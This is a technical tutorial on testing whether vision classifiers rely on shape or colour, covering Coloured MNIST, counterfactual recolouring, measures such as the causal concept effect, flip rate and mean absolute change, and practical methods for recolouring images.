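# Testing whether a vision model relies on shape by changing colour

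## What it means for a prediction to depend on shape or on colour

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Engineers build one by training a neural network on many labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. A feature is any property computable from the pixels, such as an object's outline, colour or position in the frame. When several features predict the label in the training images, the network can score well by using any of them, so the score does not show which one it depends on.

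*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. A familiar example is a classifier that labels cows correctly on grassland but misses them on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" in the training photographs. The feature that such a rule relies on is also called a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it.

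Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three give the right answer on any new image that follows the same pattern, so accuracy on such images doesn't show which rule a network uses. When the researchers moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location.

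### Coloured digits

The standard example for colour comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They started from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and made a coloured version in three steps:

1. They gave each image a preliminary label: 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
2. They flipped that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
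3. They coloured the digit red if the final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour with some probability *p*.

The value of *p* depends on the environment, meaning a batch of data collected under one set of conditions. It is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment, so the link between colour and label is reversed in the test environment. These values determine the accuracy a model can reach using a single feature.

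| Environment | Accuracy from shape alone | Accuracy from colour alone | Images whose colour and shape point to the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, *p* = 0.2 | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Training, *p* = 0.1 | 75% | 90% | 70% |
| Test, *p* = 0.9 | 75% | 10% | 30% |

Label noise limits the accuracy of predictions from shape to 75 per cent. Colour can do better in training because the recipe assigns it from the label after the noise is added, so it carries information about the noise that the digit lacks. The last column counts the matched images; the rest are mismatched, such as a green 7. Across the two training environments combined, colour gives the right label on about 65 per cent of the mismatched images, so the rule with the lowest expected error on the combined data always follows colour. Its accuracy is 85 per cent.

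Ordinary training, which minimises average error, comes close to that rule. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained this way scored 87.4 per cent on the training environments and 17.1 per cent on the test environment. A network that saw only greyscale copies scored 73.5 and 73.0. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports a rerun in which ordinary training scored 84.9 and 10.5, almost exactly what a network using only colour would score. The original network's scores are harder to interpret. Its 87.4 per cent is more than colour and shape together allow, so it had probably memorised some of the noise. Its 17.1 per cent means it departed from colour on some test images, but an average over the test set does not show whether shape was the reason.

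Someone who knows how the dataset was built can guess from a training score of 87 per cent that colour is involved, since shape alone gives at most 75 per cent. Ordinary datasets come without that information, and even here a lower score would be ambiguous. A network that scores 75 per cent on new images from the training environments may recognise shape perfectly, or it may follow colour on 71 per cent of the images and guess on the rest. On the test environment, a network using shape would still score 75 per cent, while one following colour in this way would score about 21 per cent, but that comparison needs data in which somebody has broken the link between colour and label.

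### Two meanings of "causal"

People call a feature "causal" in two senses, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A feature is causal for the task if it determines the correct label in the task as designed. Arjovsky and colleagues use the word this way when they call the digit shapes the causal features. They assign the label according to which digit the image shows (apart from the random flips), so repainting the digit afterwards does not change the label.

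A feature can also be causal for a model, meaning that changing that feature alone changes the model's output. The model is then said to rely on the feature. Two networks trained on the same images may rely on different features.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, use a barometer to show the difference between predicting something and causing it. The needle predicts the weather very well, but moving it does not change the weather. Seeing the needle may well cause a person to pack an umbrella, though. Colour plays a similar role in the digit task. Painting a green 7 red does not change its label, but it may change the classifier's answer.

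A colour test measures how much a network relies on colour, and the tester then compares the result with the design of the task. Colour is a shortcut in Coloured MNIST because of how Arjovsky and colleagues made the data, but the tester can only find out whether a given network relies on it by examining that network's outputs.

### Observing red and setting red

In the training environment with *p* = 0.2, about 80 per cent of the red images have the label 1. We can observe this by sorting the images by colour and counting. If we then paint every image in that environment red, the labels do not change. Roughly half of them were 1 to begin with, so roughly half of the red images now have the label 1.

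Causal inference has separate notation for these two quantities. P(label = 1 | colour = red) is the share of images with label 1 among those that happened to be red, here 0.8. P(label = 1 | do(colour = red)) is the share after somebody has made the images red, here about 0.5. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, describe the do-operator as giving a variable an independently chosen value, regardless of what would normally have determined it. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this removes the arrows that lead into the variable (Behnam and Wang, 2026, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*).

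The same distinction applies to a model's outputs, and there it is easier to miss. Imagine a classifier that reads shape perfectly and has no access to colour at all. In the same environment 65 per cent of the red images show a digit from 5 to 9, against 35 per cent of the green ones. The classifier will therefore output 1 for 65 per cent of red images and for 35 per cent of green images. Anyone who compared the two groups would see a gap of 30 points and might conclude that colour matters to the model. Recolouring every image would not change a single output. (A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a feature from a network's internal activations, also works from correlations.)

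Chalupka and colleagues give an example in which the correlation arises outside the image. A hidden variable puts a vertical bar into a picture and separately makes some behaviour more likely, while a horizontal bar affects the behaviour through the picture itself. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, but adding a vertical bar does not change it. A hidden variable cannot affect an image classifier's output by a separate route, because the pixels are the classifier's only input. The classifier therefore gives the same output for a given image whether the tester found the image or made it. Correlations can still mislead when the tester groups images by one feature while other features vary with it.

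We can test whether a prediction depends on a feature by comparing the model's outputs on a counterfactual pair, which is an image and an edited copy that differ only in that feature. For example, the pair might show the same handwritten 7 in green and in red. If the outputs differ, the change in colour caused the difference. A colour intervention is an edit that sets the colour and leaves everything else alone, while a shape intervention replaces or disrupts the shape and keeps the colour. These edits take care because, as Chalupka and colleagues point out, pixels constitute the features of an image rather than cause them, so changing the colour means rewriting pixels that may also carry the shape.

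Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the task to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour, so the whole test can be done on paper. Their model returns a score, and a positive score means label 1. The table gives the scores that ordinary training produces under two sets of training conditions.

| Training conditions | High digit, red | High digit, green | Low digit, red |
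|---|---|---|---|
| Digit wrong 25% of the time, colour wrong 10–20% | 0.89 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| Digit wrong 10% of the time, colour wrong 20–25% | 0.94 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The top row shows Coloured MNIST. Changing a high digit from red to green moves the score from 0.89 to −0.31, which changes the predicted class. Changing the digit but keeping it red lowers the score to 0.31, and the class stays the same. So the model relies on both features, but colour determines the class it predicts. When the link between colour and class is reversed, the model is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

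In the bottom row, the digit is the better predictor, and recolouring now halves the score without changing the class. The model's accuracy is 90 per cent in every environment, including one where the link between colour and label is reversed, which is the same as for a model that ignores colour. Accuracy alone would therefore miss the model's reliance on colour, even on a reversed test set. A counterfactual pair reveals it if the tester records the score as well as the class. The average of such changes in output is called the causal concept effect.

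### Who decides that shape is the right feature

The person who sets the task decides which solution is the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot infer from their star and moon images which solution its designers had in mind. On the pooled coloured digits, a network that follows colour does better at the task it was given than one that follows shape.

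Arjovsky and colleagues supply the missing information through their two training environments. Predicting the label from the digit is wrong 25 per cent of the time in both, while the error rate for colour differs between them. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation of the images for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. It scored 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent on the test environment. The approach also depends on the designers' choice of environments, because the same method would have favoured colour if they had kept colour's error rate constant and varied the digit's.

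Colour is often a good cue. The first example of a visual cause in Chalupka and colleagues' paper is a traffic light turning green. Kamath and colleagues list body colour among the features a cow classifier should use and background colour among those it should ignore, so colour can be a legitimate cue in one part of an image and a shortcut in another.

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, built a version of Coloured MNIST that covers both situations. They give one of two colours to 5/8 of the even digits and 3/8 of the odd ones, and the other colour to the rest. In their "spurious" regime, the chance of label 1 depends only on whether the digit is even or odd, so colour correlates with the label only because it correlates with the digit. In their "causal" regime, colour has its own effect, with one colour raising the chance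 of label 1 by *r* and the other lowering it by *r*, whether the digit is even or odd. With *r* = 0.15, changing the colour shifts the chance of label 1 by 30 percentage points.

In the causal regime, colour is real evidence about the label, so a model should respond to recolouring, although the same response counts as a fault in the spurious regime. Relying on colour can be legitimate and still fail in a new environment. Slavutsky and Blei train on positive values of *r* and include test environments where *r* is negative. There, the effect of colour that a model learned in training will push its predictions in the wrong direction. Before calling reliance on colour a mistake, a tester therefore has to establish whether colour bears on the label in this task and whether it will still do so where people use the model.

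### From image to label, or from label to image

Researchers have long disagreed about which way causation runs in digit data. Some argue that the label causes the image, because the writer has a digit in mind before drawing it. They cite the finding that extra unlabelled images usually improve classifiers, which one would not expect if images caused labels. A character in the dialogue that closes Arjovsky and colleagues' paper takes the opposite view, that people assign labels after looking at the pixels. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes that hidden variables cause both. Akbar and colleagues describe Coloured MNIST as a loop in which the image determines the label, the label determines the colour, and the colour becomes part of the image.

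For the digits, at least, we cannot tell from the data whether the label determines the digit or the digit determines the label. Kamath and colleagues generate both the digit and the colour from the label, while Arjovsky and colleagues generate the label from the digit and then the colour from the label. When the labels are balanced, both methods produce the same combinations at the same rates. Akbar and colleagues' loop also reproduces the original distribution of images and labels.

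When a trained vision model is tested, its weights are fixed and it computes its output from the pixels it receives. The image therefore causes the output, however the training labels were produced. The tester changes the colour, runs the model again and compares the two outputs.

The causal direction matters more to people who design training methods, because each direction calls for different constraints on what the network learns. Behnam and Wang treat the label as the cause of the image in the digit data. In their experiment, invariant risk minimisation scored 21.3 per cent on the reversed environment, against 27.2 per cent for ordinary training, and they attribute this poor result to a wrong assumption about direction. The evidence for their explanation is thin, because the scores varied by 11 to 13 points from run to run and a competing method built on the direction they consider correct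 scored only 10.3 per cent.

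## Choosing what to measure

Running a model on a counterfactual pair gives one output for each image. A test uses many pairs, so the tester needs a rule for combining the outputs into one number, and two reasonable rules can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Four measures cover most of what a colour test needs: the causal concept effect, the flip rate, the accuracy per cue and the mean absolute change.

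### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect for a feature with two values. Let f be the model's output, for example the probability it gives to the class "circle". For the colours red and green, the definition is

CaCE = E[ f(image) | do(colour = red) ] − E[ f(image) | do(colour = green) ]

where E means the average over images and "do", as before, means that somebody has set the colour. Statisticians know this quantity as the average treatment effect. Its value depends on which images go into the average, so an effect measured on plain coloured digits need not hold for photographs.

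If the tester can make the edits exactly, every image has a red version and a green version, and the effect is an average over n pairs:

CaCE = (1/n) × the sum over all pairs of [ f(red version) − f(green version) ]

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) use the same estimator for text in *CEBaB*. They paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews so that only one aspect, such as the food, changed, and then compared a classifier's outputs on the two versions. They call the difference for a single pair the individual causal concept effect. It explains why a model gave its output for one input, while the average measures how much the feature matters across the whole set.

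The tester has to subtract the green version's output from the red version's for every pair, whichever version is the original. Suppose the tester instead subtracts the original's output from the edited copy's, and half of the originals are red. A model that always gives red images a higher score will then show a rise on half the pairs and an equal fall on the other half, so the average will be zero.

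Colour usually has more than two values, and the same formula works for any two of them in place of red and green. To get one number for N colours, Goyal and colleagues fix a base colour and average the effects of changing it to each of the others. Their printed formula divides by N, although the sum has only N − 1 terms. Dividing by N − 1 gives a true average. When N is 2, it also agrees with the two-colour definition, whereas dividing by N would halve the effect.

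An average over colours can also hide which colours change the output. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) took a misclassified image of a synthetic room containing an object and calculated the classifier's average score for each possible floor hue. The classifier was wrong for hues between 0.2 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and would have been right between 0.6 and 0.9. A tester who compared only two hues from the lower range would have found no change of class. When a test uses many colours, it is therefore worth reporting the output for each one as well as the average.

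There may be many classes too. The output is then a list of probabilities, and so is the effect. For ten digit classes, Goyal and colleagues take the absolute difference for each class and average over the ten. This puts an unusual ceiling on the score. If all the probability moves from one class to another, two of the ten entries change by 1 and the others do not change, so the mean is 2/10, or 0.2. An effect of 0.1 on this scale is half the maximum. (Changing the digit itself gave them 0.152.)

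### A worked example with two colours and two shapes

Suppose a classifier is trained on red circles and green squares, so it could learn the task from either colour or shape alone. We then show it all four combinations of the two. The table gives the probability of "circle" for each combination, with numbers invented for illustration.

| | Red | Green | Colour effect (red minus green) |
|---|---|---|---|
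| Circle | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Square | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Shape effect (circle minus square) | 0.43 | 0.37 | |

Changing green to red raises the probability by 0.58 for a circle and by 0.52 for a square. With equal numbers of circles and squares, the average colour effect is (0.58 + 0.52)/2 = 0.55. Changing a square to a circle raises the probability by 0.43 if the object is red and by 0.37 if it is green, so the average shape effect is (0.43 + 0.37)/2 = 0.40. The model relies on both features, and somewhat more on colour. (It is a coincidence that 0.55 and 0.40 also appear in the table as probabilities.)

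This is a factorial experiment with two factors. In most such experiments, each unit receives only one treatment, so we can't observe how it would have responded to the others. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012) build their methods around that limitation in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*. But we can run a trained classifier on all four versions of an image and calculate each effect directly.

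The colour effect is slightly larger for circles than for squares. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of the other. There are two conventions for its size. Dasgupta and colleagues take half the difference between the two colour effects, which is (0.58 − 0.52)/2 = 0.03. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) takes the plain difference, 0.06. Starting from the two shape effects gives the same answers, since 0.43 − 0.37 is also 0.06. A report should state which convention it uses. (The signs printed in Dasgupta and colleagues' two-factor example contain a slip. Copying them here would give −0.40, the shape effect with its sign reversed, while their general rule gives 0.03.)

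The example also shows why the training images could not have revealed how much the model relies on colour and how much on shape. On matched images, the model gives 0.98 to red circles and 0.03 to green squares, a gap of 0.95. That gap is the sum of the two effects, 0.55 + 0.40, and any other pair with the same sum would produce it too. On mismatched images, the model gives 0.55 to red squares and 0.40 to green circles. The gap of 0.15 is the colour effect minus the shape effect. Comparing mismatched images therefore shows which feature has more influence, but measuring the influence of each requires both comparisons or the edits themselves.

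### From probabilities to classes

The tester can record the predicted class, the probability or the log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and is also called the logit. Parafita and Vitrià let the choice between class and logit depend on the application. In the worked example, the average colour effect is 3.99 in log-odds and the average shape effect is 3.38. The shape effect is therefore 85 per cent of the colour effect in log-odds, compared with 73 per cent in probabilities. The scales differ most when the model is very confident. A move from 0.99 to 0.9999 is a change of about 0.01 in probability but 4.6 in log-odds, so a tester who records probabilities may see almost no effect even when the log-odds have changed a lot.

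The flip rate uses only the predicted class:

Flip rate = (number of pairs on which the predicted class changes) / (number of pairs)

Suppose the classifier labels an image "circle" whenever the probability is at least 0.5. It then labels both red shapes as circles and both green shapes as squares. The flip rate is 100 per cent for colour and zero for shape, even though changing the shape moves the probability by 0.40 on average. Someone who reported only flips would conclude that the model ignores shape.

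That conclusion would also depend on the threshold. If we raise it to 0.6, the red square is classed as a square, and only the red circle is still classed as a circle. Changing the colour then flips the class of circles but not squares, and changing the shape flips the class of red objects but not green ones. Both flip rates are now 50 per cent, although the model's probabilities have not changed.

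Images near the threshold contribute most of the flips. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) saw this in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* when they edited faces, for example by adding make-up or changing the apparent age, and ran a smile detector on them. Its classifications were much more sensitive to these edits on faces that it had scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also counted flips from "not smiling" to "smiling" separately from flips the other way. This is worth copying because a flip rate of 20 per cent could mean that red always pushes the answer towards one class, or that it pushes different images in different directions.

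The flip rate is still useful because people who use a classifier often see only the class. It is also easy to interpret. When colour is a shortcut, recolouring an image does not change the right answer, so if the class flips, the model must be wrong on at least one of the two images. Changing the shape from a circle to a square does change the right answer, so if the class stays the same, the model must be wrong on at least one image in that pair.

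A model can change its answer when the image changes and still be wrong. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models that take images and text on 687 pairs of images. Each pair had one question, whose correct answer differed between the two images. Kimi K2.6 gave the same answer to both images in only 2.9 per cent of the pairs where it got at least one right, but it got both right in 41.6 per cent of all pairs.

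### Accuracy scored by colour and by shape

Instead of comparing the two images in a pair, we can score every prediction twice, once against the label that the colour points to and once against the label that the shape points to. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, developed this approach for any number of cues, their word for features that could predict the label. They call the result unbiased accuracy; "accuracy-per-cue" is a more descriptive name. Suppose there are K cues with L possible values each, and each value points to one of L labels. There are then L^K combinations, and the accuracy for cue k is

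acc_k = (1/L^K) × the sum over all combinations of Pr[ prediction = the label that cue k points to ]

Pr is the probability of that prediction on images that have the given combination of values but may differ in other properties. Each combination has equal weight. Otherwise matched images would dominate, as they do in the training data, and on those images a correct answer counts as evidence for every cue.

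Scimeca and colleagues prove that a model scores 1 on a cue if and only if its prediction always follows that cue. Its score on every other cue is then 1/L.

Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, giving nine combinations, and a model always follows colour. Scored by shape, the model is right only when the shape points to the same label as the colour, which happens in three of the nine combinations, or 1/3. The same reasoning applies with more cues. If each cue has L values, exactly one value of any other cue agrees with a given colour, so the two cues agree in 1/L of all combinations. No model can therefore score 1 on two cues at once. Two of the three types of network that Scimeca and colleagues trained on coloured shapes reached this limit, scoring close to 100 per cent for colour and 33.3 per cent for the other cues.

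In the worked example L is 2. At a threshold of 0.5 every prediction follows colour, so the accuracy is 1 for colour and 1/2 for shape. The proposition describes this pattern for a model perfectly biased towards colour, yet the shape effect is 0.40. Like the flip rate, the measure misses this effect because it starts from the predicted class. Using the probabilities avoids the problem. If the model drew its answer at random according to the probabilities in the table, its accuracy would be 0.775 for colour and 0.70 for shape. With two classes and two values per cue, these figures are always one half plus half the average effect, so they contain the same information as the causal concept effect.

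A score of 1/L is also ambiguous by itself. A model that always answers "circle" scores 1/2 on both colour and shape, and so does one that guesses. A score of 1/L on shape shows that the prediction ignores shape only when the model also scores 1 on some other cue.

### When opposite changes cancel

The causal concept effect averages signed changes, so a feature with a strong influence can have an average effect of zero. Suppose red raises the probability of "circle" by 0.4 on half of the images and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half. The average effect is then (0.4 − 0.4)/2 = 0.

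A model can use colour even when the average effect of colour is zero. For example, it might give a score of 0.7 to red circles and green squares and 0.3 to green circles and red squares. Red then raises the score by 0.4 for circles and lowers it by 0.4 for squares, so the average colour effect is zero. The average shape effect is also zero, and the accuracy-per-cue is 1/2 for both features, as it would be for a model that guesses. The interaction is 0.40 by Dasgupta and colleagues' convention, so the model depends on the two features only through their interaction.

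The usual remedy is the mean absolute change, which drops the signs before averaging:

Mean absolute change = (1/n) × the sum over all pairs of | f(red version) − f(green version) |

In this example the mean absolute change is 0.4 for colour and 0.4 for shape. The flip rate would also have revealed the dependence, since every edit changes the class at a threshold of 0.5. In the earlier worked example all the changes had the same sign, so the mean absolute change equals the causal concept effect. The mean absolute change is never smaller than the size of the signed average, and a large difference between them means that changing the feature moves the model's output in different directions for different images.

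Denton and colleagues write that the signed average will be near zero "only if" the classifier is blind to the edit, but the example shows that this is wrong. In a footnote, they describe the mean absolute change as useful but less relevant to systematic bias. That preference is fair for their purpose, since the sign shows whether make-up makes the detector report more smiles overall. The absolute version is safer for deciding whether a model relies on colour at all, but the tester should check how a paper computes it. Abraham and colleagues define an "absolute" causal concept effect that takes the absolute value after averaging over the inputs, so it would still be zero in the example.

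Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, demonstrate the same problem with simulated data. The outcome rises steeply with one variable when a second variable is positive and falls just as steeply when it is negative. A model fitted to the data learned this pattern, but a plot of its average prediction against the first variable was almost flat. The paper's solution is to draw one line for each observation. In data on Boston house prices, these lines showed that the predicted price rose with the age of the homes in districts where homes had more rooms, and fell with age where they had fewer. A tester can similarly calculate the effect of colour separately for each shape or class before averaging.

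When effects differ between groups, the average also depends on each group's share of the images. If 90 per cent of the images in the cancelling example were circles, the signed colour effect would be 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32 instead of zero, even though the model was the same.

Because the mean absolute change ignores signs, any small disturbances that the editing causes add to it instead of cancelling out. The flip rate can also mislead, since a model that picks one of two classes at random each time will give different answers on about half of all pairs, whatever the edit. Both measures therefore need a baseline, which sham edits can provide.

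### Comparing colour with shape

Reporting the two effects separately avoids two problems with combining them into one score. Researchers who study shape and texture often compute such a score from images that have the shape of one class and the texture of another. They count how often the model names each class, then divide the shape count by the sum of the two counts. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with 8 per cent shape accuracy and 2 per cent texture accuracy gets the same ratio as one with 80 and 20 per cent. The ratio can also rise during development solely because the model has become worse at using texture.

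Kim and colleagues also warn against counting only some of the labels. If a model's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test limited to cats and dogs will record "cat", as if the model had recognised a cue that it missed. For the same reason, a flip rate should use the model's top answer among all its classes.

Even two separate numbers are comparable only if the edits are of similar strength. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, examined tests that measure how much accuracy a model loses when an image is blurred to remove texture or distorted to disrupt shape. A large loss may mean that the model relies on the feature, or just that the edit destroyed a lot of information about the class. To distinguish these explanations, they used a fixed set of hand-designed image features to estimate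 how distinct the classes remain after an edit. Their index is 1 − J(edited)/J(clean), where J is the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. When they compared edits with similar index values, all five of the convolutional networks (a common type of image classifier) they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion. This suggests that these networks rely more on texture, whereas earlier work that didn't match edits this way had suggested that convolutional networks rely more on shape.

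Their index only estimates the damage, because it depends on the features chosen to calculate it. The problem it addresses also applies to colour. In the worked example, each edit replaces a value typical of one class with a value typical of the other, so 0.55 and 0.40 are reasonably comparable. If we had turned red objects grey while still turning circles into full squares, the colour edit would have been weaker, and that alone might have explained a smaller colour effect.

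### Why the test needs both arms

If recolouring a thousand images has no effect on a model's answers, this shows that the model does not depend on the colours tested, but not that it uses shape. Circles in the training set may have been larger than squares, had a smoother texture or appeared on a different background, and the model could be using any of these differences. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons used location. A model that always gives the same answer also has a colour effect of zero, as does one that guesses, apart from random variation.

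The tester also cannot rule out the alternatives by listing them. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on faces whose age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks were perfectly accurate on matched images, but none of the three cues alone accounted for this. The researchers suggest that the networks had also learned a cue that nobody had labelled.

To show that a model relies on shape, we have to change the shape and see the output change. The test therefore has two arms, one that changes colour with shape fixed and one that changes shape with colour fixed. Both should start from all combinations of colour and shape. For example, suppose a model answers "circle" if an object is red, round or both. If we start only from red circles, both effects are zero although the model uses both features, because an object that loses its colour is still round and one that loses its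 shape is still red. Over all four combinations, each effect is 0.5, because each change alters the answer in half of the cases.

The table below assumes that the tester has done this and measured both effects as the mean absolute change in probability. "Small" means no larger than the change that sham edits produce.

| Colour effect | Shape effect | Reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
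| Large | Small | The model relies on colour, and there is no sign that it relies on shape. | Whether the shape edit was strong enough to turn one class's shape into another's. |
| Small | Large | The model relies on shape and not on colour, for the colours and images tested. | Whether the shape edit also changed size, texture or position. |
| Large | Large | The model relies on both, as in the worked example. | The flip rate and the mismatched images, to see which feature decides the class, and the interaction, to see whether one effect depends on the other feature. |
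| Small | Small | There is no sign that the model relies on either. It may use texture, size or background, give a constant answer, or guess. | Accuracy on unedited images: if it is high, the model is using some other feature. Log-odds, in case the probabilities are too close to 0 or 1 to move. |

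## Recolouring an image without changing its shape

The colour part of the test needs an edited copy of each image that changes the colour but keeps the shape. Re-rendering a synthetic scene comes closest to this. Testers have less control with photographs. From most control to least, they can recolour the pixels inside an object's outline, shift the hue of the whole image, swap its colour channels or remove the colour altogether.

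### Re-rendering and masks

When a program drew the image, the tester can change the colour setting and run the program again. Coloured MNIST is the simplest case, because the program that paints a grey digit red can paint the same digit green. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) uses 3D Shapes, a collection of rendered rooms in which the floor, the walls and the object each have their own hue setting. Changing a hue leaves the outline, position, camera and lighting the same. Brightness may change, since a yellow object usually reflects more light than a blue one. A renderer that simulates light bouncing between surfaces will also tint the floor beside the object. The main drawback is that a result on rendered rooms may not hold for photographs.

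To recolour an object in a photograph, the tester needs a mask that marks the object's pixels. *ColorBench* (2025), a benchmark of how vision-language models handle colour, uses a segmentation model to find the regions of an image. It then shifts the hue of a target region, the largest region or the entire image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gives nine versions of each original. Comparing these versions helps to separate the effect of the object's colour from that of colour elsewhere.

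Recolouring only the pixels inside a mask leaves the background untouched but creates an artificial line around the object. Pixels along the outline blend the object with the background, so the edit leaves a thin fringe of the old colour or spills the new one outwards. This line may make the object's shape easier to detect. Reflections of the object on nearby surfaces also keep the old colour. Inside the mask, changing the hue is better than filling the region with one flat colour, because a flat fill erases the shading and texture.

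### Shifting the hue

Hue is a position on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. The HSV and HSL colour systems describe each pixel by its hue, its saturation and a measure of lightness, so a tester can add an angle to the hue and leave the other two numbers alone. This keeps the largest and smallest of the pixel's red, green and blue values unchanged.

Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, perform the shift differently. They treat red, green and blue as three axes in space and rotate every pixel around the line of greys, where all three values are equal. For an angle θ, with a = (1 − cos θ)/3 and b = (sin θ)/√3, the new values are

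new red = (cos θ + a) × red + (a − b) × green + (a + b) × blue

new green = (a + b) × red + (cos θ + a) × green + (a − b) × blue

new blue = (a − b) × red + (a + b) × green + (cos θ + a) × blue

At 120 degrees, a and b are both 1/2 and cos θ is −1/2, so every coefficient is 0 or 1. The rotation moves red into the green channel, green into blue and blue into red.

Rotation by other angles can produce impossible colours. Rotating pure red (1, 0, 0) by 60 degrees gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). An image can't store a negative amount of blue, so the software sets it to zero. Rotating back by 60 degrees then gives (8/9, 2/9, 2/9), a paler red than the original. Yang and colleagues measured this error on whole images by dividing the colour wheel into equal steps. The restored images were off by more than 7 per cent on average unless the steps were multiples of 120 degrees. Shifting the hue in HSL avoided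 the problem. Rotation and a hue shift in HSV generally agree only at multiples of 120 degrees, although Lengyel and colleagues describe them as equivalent. A 60-degree shift in HSV turns pure red into bright yellow (1, 1, 0), while rotating it and setting the negative blue to zero gives a darker yellow (2/3, 2/3, 0).

Neither method changes white, grey or black, which have no hue. A hue shift therefore can't test whether a model relies on the colour of a white swan, though it may turn the lake behind the swan pink. If accuracy falls when testers shift the whole image, the changed background may be the cause.

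### Permuting channels and removing colour

A channel permutation reassigns the three colour values of every pixel. It needs no mask and no clipping, and it keeps every edge that was visible in any one channel. It does change brightness, because the channels contribute unequally to it. The usual formula for luminance, from the broadcasting standard ITU-R 601, is

Y = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

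A strawberry-red pixel with RGB values 200, 40 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 255 has a luminance of 59.8 + 23.5 + 5.7 = 89. The table shows how different edits affect the pixel.

| Edit | Red | Green | Blue | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 50 | 89 |
| Hue shift of 60° in HSV | 200 | 190 | 40 | 176 |
| Rotation of 60° about the greys, clipped | 153 | 143 | 0 | 130 |
| Permutation that turns red into green | 50 | 200 | 40 | 137 |
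| Permutation that turns red into blue | 40 | 50 | 200 | 64 |
| Greyscale | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |

One permutation makes the pixel 54 per cent brighter and the other makes it 28 per cent darker, although both use the same three numbers. The hue shift in HSV nearly doubles the luminance while leaving V (value) at 200. A model that responds to brightness could change its answer because of these brightness changes alone.

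Greyscale conversion replaces all three values with the luminance. This preserves brightness exactly but can remove some of the shape, because colours of equal luminance become the same grey. A leaf green of (40, 120, 58) also comes out as 89, so a strawberry of our red lying on leaves of that green would lose its outline.

### Which colour to change it to

The new colour determines which question the test answers. To find out whether a model uses colour as a shortcut, the tester gives the object a colour associated with another class in the training data. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) did this by hand with pictures of trees, because maples are often pictured with red, orange or yellow leaves and oaks with green ones. When three autumn maples were turned green, a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) labelled two of them oak and one willow. Five trees that the network had labelled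 oak were also recoloured. It relabelled two as maple, and gave maple a higher probability for the other three without changing their label. Eight images are too few to estimate reliably how often recolouring changes the label, but random disturbance would be unlikely to shift the predictions so consistently towards the class that the new colour suggests.

Recolouring an image with a colour that never occurred in training instead tests whether the model handles unfamiliar colours. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) tests this with digits whose hues run from 0 to 120 degrees in training and from 120 to 360 degrees in the test. If the training hues carry no information about the digit, errors on the new hues show that the network generalises poorly, not that it uses colour as a shortcut.

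A network may misclassify a photograph of a strawberry recoloured blue because it learned to associate blue with blueberries, or because it has never processed a blue object of that shape. Its wrong answers help to distinguish these explanations, because they should mostly be "blueberry" if the network relies on the colour association, but spread across many classes if the unfamiliar combination is the problem.

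Removing the colour shows whether the model needs it. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) tried this on SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On three sets of simulated tasks, greyscale input cut its success rate from 81.2 to 0 per cent, from 89.4 to 10 and from 58.4 to 0. A second copy, trained on images with large random changes to hue, saturation and brightness, did about as well in greyscale as in colour.

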